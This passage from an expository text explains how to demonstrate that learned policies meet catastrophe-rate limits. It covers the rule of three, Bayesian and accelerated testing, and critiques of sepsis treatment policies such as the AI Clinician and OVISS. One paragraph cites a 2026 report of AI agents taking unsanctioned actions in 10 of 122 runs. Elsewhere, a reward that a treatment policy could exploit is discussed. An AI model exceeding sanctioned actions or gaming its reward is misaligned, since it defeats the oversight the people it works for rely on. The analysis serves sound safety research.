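| Aviation, hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less per flight hour | One failure condition that would seriously injure or kill a small number of people |
| SIL 4, continuous use | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | Dangerous failures of one safety function |
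| SIL 4, on demand | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | Failures of one safety function when needed |
| US drivers, 2013 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | Deaths on the road, whatever the cause |

At an average of 30 miles per hour, the figure for drivers is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This is hundreds of times the aviation figure, mostly because it includes all road deaths, while the aviation figure covers a single failure condition. It is about three times the 10⁻⁷ budget for all of an aircraft's systems, though that comparison is also inexact because the budget is for accidents rather than deaths.

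In the two-action example, B's risk is 1 in 1,000 per use. If each use took an hour, that risk would be a million times the aviation figure.

### A fixed limit or "no worse than a human"

A safety standard can be absolute, with the acceptable catastrophe rate set in advance, or relative, with a new system accepted if it is at least as safe as what it replaces. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, find versions of the relative standard in European transport safety, where a new system must be "globally at least equivalent", and in US medical regulation, where a device can qualify through "substantial equivalence" to an existing one.

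A fixed limit on the catastrophe rate and a comparison with the present risk can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose surgeons lose 1 patient in 200 in a certain operation, and a robot would lose 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would exclude the robot, and five patients in every 1,000 would continue to die instead of one. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as a case where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the present risk, because surgery by humans is also prone to failure.

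But the usefulness of a relative standard depends on its baseline. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a car that matches it is more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. The average also includes old cars and country roads, while an automated taxi may be new and stay in the city. Matching a human rate can also still mean many deaths. At 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive in a year would result in about 33,000 deaths.

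Accidents can also cluster when many hospitals run the same policy. A flaw in that policy can harm patients at all of them in the same week, whereas one surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients. Equal average accident rates don't capture this difference, so there is a case for holding the policy to a stricter standard than the surgeon.

### The rule of three

Whichever standard applies, someone has to show that the system meets it. Suppose a policy has completed n independent trials without a failure. If its failure probability per trial is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

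(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which is the basis for several calculations in earlier sections, such as the upper limit of 0.6% after 500 clean records of B.

| Limit per trial | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean test at one trial per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
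| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 342,000 years |

The 95% confidence level describes the test rather than the probability that the policy is safe. If the policy's true catastrophe rate were at or above the limit, at most one test in twenty would finish without a failure. A policy that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing the required trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of passing needs a policy with a catastrophe rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

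A clean record says less about the future than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 99% chance of 1,000 further uses without a catastrophe, this observer needs 99,000 clean uses. The rule of three asks for 300,000, because it bounds the failure rate with 95% confidence instead of averaging over the rates that remain possible.

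A small test can still show that a system exceeds a failure limit if failures are common. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 agent runs. The observed rate is 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. If the runs were independent and typical of normal use, this result rules out a rate of 1% or less. But 122 runs without any such action would only have shown that the rate was below about 2.4%, so a test of this size could not show that a system meets a stricter limit. An unsanctioned action is not necessarily a catastrophe, so the interval does not estimate a catastrophe rate.

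### What driving records can show

For cars, it is natural to count each mile as one trial. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

This only shows that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are somewhat better is harder, because the test must distinguish two similar rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites 4.97 billion miles as the distance needed to show a fatality rate 20% below the human one, which would take the same fleet about 227 years. Both mileages come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. It concluded that test driving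 alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before automated cars go on sale.

Fewer miles are needed to demonstrate safety on more frequent outcomes. Kalra and Paddock also used human baselines of 77 injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the human baseline. Large fleets can't expect to avoid every injury and crash, but they can compare their counts with those expected at the human rates.

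Driverless fleets now have enough mileage for some of these comparisons. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published an analysis of 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They reported 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse than their benchmark for human drivers. At national rates, human drivers would be expected to have about 108 reported crashes and 44 injuries over that distance, but only 0.6 deaths, so even if the taxis were as deadly as average drivers, there would be a 54% chance of no deaths.

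The injury figures are therefore informative, but we can learn little from the number of deaths over this distance. We can infer fewer deaths from fewer injuries if we assume that automated cars have about the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers. This is plausible for ordinary collisions, but it could be false if automated cars fail in new ways, such as by not recognizing that a person is under the wheels. The comparison also depends on benchmarks that cover the same roads and count crashes in the same way, and in this case the operator evaluated its own cars.

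Direct evidence about deaths can come after deployment, when many more cars are on the road. This may be acceptable for an outcome that is already common among human drivers, but the evidence comes too late for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

### Why testing stops short of 10⁻⁹

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

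They then checked whether a developer could extrapolate from progress in debugging. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after removing one fault and 0.0008 after removing six. A system that processes ten inputs per second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the mission requirement. If the trend continued exactly, the developer would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

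Faster testing helps most with systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs every second, so it has many chances to fail in an hour of operation. A system that receives one input a day could show the same reliability in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A policy that recommends a daily drug dose works on this schedule. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually need more computation per input, and that the tester must also determine whether each answer was right. For a drug dose, that may mean waiting to see what happens to the patient.

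Engineers achieve very low failure rates in hardware by using redundant components. Two components that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰, provided the failures are independent. If 1% of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, the joint probability is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams do not fail independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A learned policy and a backup trained on the same data are also unlikely to fail independently.

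The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, so aviation regulators don't ask for a test of 3 billion flight hours. Instead, manufacturers analyse how combinations of component failures could lead to a catastrophe, and estimate the probability that this happens. They also follow strict procedures for specifying, checking and documenting the design, which are meant to limit design errors but don't give a probability for them. It isn't obvious how to apply this approach to a neural network, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so nobody can check it line by line.

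### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine a test with earlier evidence, such as simulations or the verification of an emergency braking system. The assessor starts with a prior distribution over possible failure rates and updates it using the test results. If the data contain no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify a complete distribution.

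Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The method then finds, among all priors that fit this statement, the one that gives the lowest confidence that the rate is below the required limit p.

After n clean trials, that worst prior has just two possible rates. It puts probability θ on ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and 1 − θ on a rate just above p, the best rate that misses the requirement. Bayes' rule then gives

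confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human fatality rate, with an engineering goal of a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is no worse than a human, while an assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The RAND calculation gave 275 million.

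The first result depends heavily on the prior. The assessor was already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver, so the test only had to raise that confidence by five percentage points. With a prior confidence of 95%, no test miles would be necessary. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates.

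The same calculation applies to the two-action example, where the limit is 1 in 100,000 per use. With 90% prior confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10 million, about 75,000 uses without a catastrophe are enough, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. But the 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini describe a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but that the developer can test for only a thousand. The assessor then has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

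A method meant to be cautious can still give an optimistic answer. The worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below p, may be too favourable for another, such as what the average rate is, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it leads to unjustified optimism. Salako and Muhammad find a similar problem with records that lack detail. For example, a log may show that a car's safety monitor made mistakes, but not whether each one was needless braking or a missed hazard. In their examples, even conservative use of such data could produce dangerously optimistic claims.

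### Making rare failures common

Other methods are meant to get more information from each trial. They all require the tester to control the conditions, which usually means using a simulator.

Importance sampling tests the policy under conditions that make failure more likely, then weights the failures to estimate the rate under normal conditions. If a situation s normally occurs with probability x(s) and the tester presents it with probability y(s), each failure in it is weighted by x(s)/y(s). Suppose a car fails only on black ice, which it meets on 1 trip in 10,000, and fails on 1% of those trips, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. Ordinary testing needs about 100 million trips to observe 100 failures. If the tester puts ice on every simulated trip, about 100 failures occur in 10,000 trips, and each is weighted by 1/10,000.

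This 10,000-fold gain depends on the tester knowing how common ice is and on the car failing only on ice. If ice is ten times as common as the tester believes, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. If the car also fails once in 100,000 trips on dry roads, a test consisting only of icy trips misses a risk ten times as large as the one it measures. The tester can avoid the second error by including dry trips, but it would take about 100,000 of them, on average, to see one failure. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods of this kind typically depend on detailed data or validated models.

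Adversarial search uses past failures to choose which conditions to test. Uesato and colleagues applied it to a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a network to predict failures from the starting conditions. A reliable agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used failures of weaker versions from earlier in its training. They then tested the final agent in the conditions where the network predicted failure was most likely. This method found failures, and estimated their rate, several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days.

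The approach assumes that strong and weak versions of an agent fail in similar situations. If the final agent has a new weakness, the search may test the wrong conditions. A search that finds no failures also doesn't give a failure rate by itself. To estimate the rate, the tester has to know how likely the search was to choose each condition, and every condition that could cause a failure has to have some chance of being chosen.

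Feng and colleagues applied a related idea to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the vehicle under test, and removed uneventful stretches of driving from the training data to concentrate learning on critical moments. They tested a real automated vehicle on a track, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

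If the same gain applied to the 275 million miles needed to demonstrate a human-level fatality rate, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough. However, the corrected rate depends on the model of how other drivers normally behave. The virtual traffic also tests only for dangers that arise from traffic, so it would not reveal, for example, that low sun blinds the camera on a particular bridge.

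Even with a simulator, a tester with no other evidence needs 3 million real trips without a failure outside the simulator's range to show that such failures occur less than once in a million trips. A better simulator can make these failures less likely, but it can't show how likely they are. Most of the risk from catastrophes that nobody has thought of may lie outside the simulator's range.

### When the system or its surroundings change

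The rule of three assumes that all trials are independent and have the same failure probability, and neither is certain in practice. If 3,000 test runs consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times in a simulator with trivial changes, they may contain little more information than 30 runs. The upper limit on the failure probability is then about 10% instead of 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests in which one failure changes the probability of the next.

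Software updates are a more serious problem, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Each update changes a policy that keeps learning, and the Road Runner agent described earlier became dangerous again after 16 million frames of fairly safe play. An offline policy stays fixed after training, so it is easier to test, but the patients it treats or the roads it drives on can still change.

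Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, and that running the system for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one set of test data, the ratio of total testing time to the estimated average time to the next failure was 22 after 40 failures and 70 after 130.

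Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be wasteful, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim of human-level safety with the strong prior. Version B then replaces it:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death that B needs |
|---|---|
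| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, B needs more miles than A did because the assessor is no longer 90% sure that the car meets the engineering goal, and has only a weaker belief that B is no worse than A. A 1% doubt about the update accounts for 19 million miles, which a developer that updates its software every few weeks could hardly drive for each update.

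More evidence about A can make B harder to approve. An extremely long clean record makes the assessor almost certain that A is safe. The remaining worst case is that A is nearly perfect and B is not, and further miles with A make this case more likely. The assessor can find out whether it is true only by testing B.

The same calculation applies when the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They estimate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. The exact figure is doubtful, because they give a worst-case confidence of 84.4% for 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, but a prior that meets all their stated conditions gives only 82.7%. Their general result, that evidence from the old conditions helps less and less as it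 accumulates, is more robust.

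## What has offline reinforcement learning shown in clinical treatment?

Much of the research on offline reinforcement learning in intensive care concerns sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors support circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels, but disagree about how much to give and when.

### The AI Clinician

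*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known system, a policy trained on 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and used 48 recorded variables to assign each step to one of 750 states. At each step the policy chooses one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses, for 25 possible actions. The only reward comes at the end: 100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if the patient dies.

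The researchers estimated transition probabilities by counting, allowed only doses that doctors had given fairly often in the same state, and computed the best policy for the resulting model. They repeated this for 500 groupings of the patients and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its estimated value, although the planning within each model did not use such a bound. The highest of 500 such bounds is not itself a 95% bound, because on average up to 25 of them could lie above their policies' true values, and choosing the highest makes picking one of those more likely.

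Komorowski and colleagues tested the chosen policy on a second database, using records of 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Without discounting, a mortality of m gives a value of 100 − 200m, so 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%. The patients' actual hospital mortality was 16.4%. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors, and less fluid on average.

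### How a high average can hide a harmful recommendation

No patient in either database was treated by the policy, so its value had to come from patients whom doctors treated. This is off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician study used weighted importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight

w = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action) / (doctors' probability of it)

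and then takes the weighted average of the patients' returns. Patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice get large weights and the others count for almost nothing. The researchers let the policy follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. Where doctors were equally likely to choose either of two actions, a single departure from the recommendation therefore makes a patient's weight 2,376 times smaller.

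Few patients' treatment can match the policy for long. The average record has about 14 steps. If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, treatment matches the policy throughout for about 4% of patients, or 150 of the 3,417 in the Boston test set. With 50% agreement, the expected number is 0.2.

The effective sample size shows how much information remains:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

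Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients, of whom 990 have a weight of 0.01, nine have a weight of 5 and one has a weight of 50. The weights add up to 104.9 and their squares to about 2,725, so n_eff is about 4. If 200 patients died, all of them among the 990, the estimated mortality under the new policy is 2/104.9, or 1.9%. If the patient with a weight of 50 had died as well, the estimate would be about 50%.

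Such an estimate can easily miss a harmful policy. If the new policy killed one patient in ten, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten heavily weighted patients survived. As with the benchmark scores discussed earlier, resampling the data to get a confidence interval would not reveal the problem.

A second problem is confounding, which remains even with plenty of data. Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, and the recorded state may not fully capture how sick a patient is. Suppose one state contains equal numbers of mildly and severely ill patients, and doctors give a drug to 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the mildly ill:

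| Treatment | Mortality, mildly ill | Mortality, severely ill | Mortality in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 4% | 40% | 36.4% |
| No drug | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |

The drug helps both groups, but in the records it looks nearly four times as deadly as doing nothing. Pessimism does not correct this. With 10,000 records of each option, the Hoeffding penalty is only 1.2 percentage points, so the LCB rule withholds the drug. More records of the same kind would shrink the penalty further.

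A third problem is that doctors rarely used some of the recommended doses. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, offers as evidence of safety that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it at most 5% of the time. The training data contain roughly 260 decisions per state, so 5% is about 13 records. Even if all 13 patients had survived the next step, the 95% upper limit on the risk of death at that step would be about 21%.

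The system's safeguard could also remove evidence of harm. Komorowski and colleagues excluded any transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) that occurred fewer than five times. If 400 patients in the same state received the same dose and four died immediately, the model would omit those deaths but keep the dose as an option. This is the error described earlier for deleted records of harm.

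### The critics and the reply

Several of these difficulties were known before the AI Clinician appeared. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that the way researchers summarize a patient's history, the variance of the estimators and confounding can all make a treatment policy look better than it is. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's five authors, co-wrote that paper. They also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which cautions that badly used systems can reproduce bad practice.

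Jeter, Josef and colleagues made the most direct attack in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. It is hard to believe that withholding both drugs from every septic patient would save lives, so they concluded that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. They attributed the result to importance sampling, which they said ignores the difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

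Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for about 15 hours when blood pressure was often below the usual target of 65 mmHg. They blamed the reward, which depends only on survival and gives no credit for restoring blood pressure. They also blamed the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor and the pressure can recover, so the averaged record may show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving the drug.

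Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, which used one-hour steps and was trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They argued that a single patient proves little and that this one was unusual, because the doctors too had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours. They defended the survival reward by arguing that treatments that improve short-term measurements such as blood pressure have sometimes worsened survival. They also stressed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

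The objection about the single patient is fair, because a reconstruction with different data can't show how often the original system would leave low blood pressure untreated. A high average value can't show this either, so the frequency remained unknown until someone counted the cases.

The reply is weaker on the untreated patients. It explains that importance sampling discards everyone who received a drug, so the no-drug policy is scored on the healthiest patients. It argues that the AI Clinician cannot have the same problem because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the policy does not simply recommend doing nothing, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were as sick as the rest. The reply also concedes, in explaining the no-drug score, that a policy can score well because of which patients it is judged on.

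Two other pieces of evidence for the new policy have similar limits. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated the doctors' own policy in their model, predicted mortality was 22.47% against an actual 22.5%. This tests the model on treatments doctors commonly gave, not on those where the new policy differs. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones. Confounding could produce that pattern, since the sickest patients may need unusual doses. The reply adds that the comparison averaged each patient's dose differences, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

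Later work found that results depend heavily on design choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* trained a deep learning method on data from septic patients and found that the learned policy could change significantly with the input features, the length of a time step, the reward and even the random seed. In 2024, Luo and colleagues published a position paper based on more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation metric and the problem setup, and under some combinations a random policy beat the trained ones. They criticized the field for often leaving out the simple baselines needed to detect such results.

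### Counting hazardous decisions

Members of the original team later tested the AI Clinician's safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked clinical experts to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. They then counted how often doctors and the policy made each hazardous choice in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, a test that does not depend on the policy's estimated value.

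| Situation | Hazardous choice | Times the situation occurred | Doctors made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

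The first hazard is the one that Jeter and colleagues had seen in their single patient. The original AI Clinician made the hazardous choice less often than doctors in three of the four situations. The difference was not statistically significant in the third situation, which was by far the rarest. Across all four situations, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079, about 7% fewer.

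Festor and colleagues then trained a new policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a figure chosen by trial and error. This reduced the number of hazardous choices to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made. The retrained policy tended to recommend more low-dose vasopressors, probably to correct untreated low blood pressure.

The paper describes the hazards as safety constraints, but the policy could violate them for a penalty of 30. If survival and death were still worth 100 and −100, that penalty equals a change of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival, so the policy would choose a hazardous action if the estimated gain in survival was larger than that. The retrained version still made a hazardous choice at 1.9% of all data points.

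The comparison with doctors is also less clear than it appears from the totals. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, so some of these decisions may have been deliberate. Some patients were near the end of life, and others, such as those with bleeding around the brain, may have needed an unusually high blood pressure. The statistical test treats every data point as independent, although each patient contributes many. Festor and colleagues did not measure whether the hazardous choices led to worse outcomes, because that would again have required off-policy evaluation.

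Their value estimates show why they were cautious. The original policy scored 99.5 (interquartile range 99.5 to 99.5), the retrained policy 90 and the doctors 0. On a scale from −100 to 100, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, and 0 that half die. About a fifth of the patients in the 2018 study died within 90 days, which would put the doctors near 60 before discounting. If the scale was unchanged, none of these scores can be a realistic estimate of survival, despite the narrow range around 99.5.

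Counting hazards avoids that problem because it requires only the policy's recommendations, not their consequences. It can reveal dangerous recommendations that are hard to see in an average. But it finds only dangers that experts have listed, and Festor and colleagues mention some they left out, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure.

### Learning which treatments to avoid

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi et al., 2021) introduced another approach, which uses the data to identify dangerous treatments. A medical dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next. The learner looks for treatments that are likely to lead to a dead end, not for the best treatment, so that doctors can avoid the dangerous ones and choose among the rest.

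The learner gets a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The best achievable value of giving treatment a in state s is then

Q_D(s, a) = −(lowest probability of death that any later treatment can achieve)

In a dead end this equals −1 for every treatment. The security condition requires that if a treatment leads to a dead end with probability λ or more, the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. A policy meets the condition if

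π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A patient who reaches a dead end dies regardless of later treatment, so the probability of death after a is at least λ. Q_D is therefore at most −λ, and the right side is at most 1 − λ.

The condition forbids only treatments that always lead to a dead end. It allows a treatment that does so half the time to be used half the time, which by itself still sends a quarter of patients into a dead end. It barely restricts treatments that rarely end in disaster. If B's catastrophe in the two-action example is a patient's death, the condition allows B 99.9% of the time. In practice, the method raises a flag when the estimated risk crosses a threshold, and no useful threshold would be low enough to flag B.

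Fatemi and colleagues trained one network to discover dead ends and a second, which learns from survival instead of death, to confirm them. They reported that dead ends appear in the records of septic patients, and that the treatments doctors gave sometimes differed from those rated as secure. Nobody can check directly that a given patient was beyond help, because the records contain only the treatment that the patient received. Confounding is also a problem, since a drug that doctors reserve for dying patients will look like a cause of death.

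Because Q_D assumes the best later treatment, it is also prone to the overestimation described earlier. The distributional version by Killian and colleagues (2023) counters this by penalizing unfamiliar treatments, and evaluates each treatment by its CVaR instead of its mean. On intensive care data, it warned of danger 10 hours earlier on average than the earlier method and improved detection by 20%. Part of such a gain comes from the choice of settings, because at a fixed threshold a smaller α can only lower the values, which produces more warnings both for patients who die and for those who survive.

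Both papers measured something closer to catastrophe than average return is. But death is common in these data, so the networks had enough examples to learn from. The results do not show that the method would detect a treatment that kills one patient in a thousand.

### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second drug, vasopressin. The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addresses the narrower question of when to add vasopressin. It used records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to learn a policy that decides each hour only whether to start the drug. The reward combines survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose.

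Among 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87%, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (95% confidence interval, 9% to 27%).

OVISS improved on the AI Clinician study by taking external data from three separate sources and looking for signs of confounding. It also used a simpler action, which makes matches more likely. But among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour. The result lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain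 the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and mortality by a risk ratio of 1.46. Prompt control of the infection, which the data did not include, could be such a factor.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, raise a problem with the reward, which subtracts 20 points for death and adds 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine. Ignoring discounting and the other reward components, a patient whose dose falls in 21 separate hours before death has a positive return. Vasopressin also tends to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so the policy can gain points by starting vasopressin whether or not the patient lives longer. They suggest repeating the analysis with a penalty for death that the smaller rewards cannot outweigh.

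They also consider the comparison weak. OVISS beat three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, but current guidance mentions thresholds of 0.25 to 0.5. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a much smaller effect on mortality, with a relative risk of 0.95 and a confidence interval that includes 1 (no effect). Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care specialist, likewise notes in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

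OVISS did not measure rare harm. Its clinical outcomes were mortality, kidney replacement therapy, and mechanical ventilation. Kidney replacement therapy was less common when treatment agreed with the rule, but mechanical ventilation was not. Following the rule would have given vasopressin to about 5,700 more of the 10,217 patients. If the drug caused a serious complication in one patient in 1,000, there would have been about six more complications, far too few to affect any of the reported results.

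### Tests on patients

A randomized trial removes confounding because chance, not the patient's condition, determines the treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their rule needs such a trial before anyone uses it at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, still describes most of the evidence on AI guidance for fluids as retrospective and suitable only for generating hypotheses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how the AI Clinician's suggestions for 24 patient scenarios influenced doctors' prescribing, but did not study their effect on patients' health.

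Trials of the general strategies that these systems favour provide indirect evidence. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. A large trial of a similar strategy found no difference in mortality at 90 days, according to clinicians who reviewed it for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal. This result does not support the idea that the shift in average doses would save many lives, though it does not rule out a benefit from adapting doses to each patient.

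For vasopressin, the closest test is VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), each hospital alternates monthly between starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach 0.1 µg/kg/min and starting it when they reach 0.4 µg/kg/min. The trial tests whether starting earlier reduces deaths within 28 days, but it does not test the OVISS rule, which also considers lactate, organ function and time since the onset of shock.

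VASSPR also includes direct checks for harm. Staff who do not know which strategy a patient was assigned review the records for known side effects of vasopressin, and an independent board examines safety every six months. The AI Clinician study and OVISS could not check their policies this way because no patients had been assigned to follow them.

Even this trial can reveal little about very rare harm. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. With half of them assigned to earlier treatment, there is a 36% chance that a side effect striking one patient in 1,000 would not occur in that group at all. If it did occur and was fatal, one or two extra deaths would not be noticeable among the roughly 300 expected.
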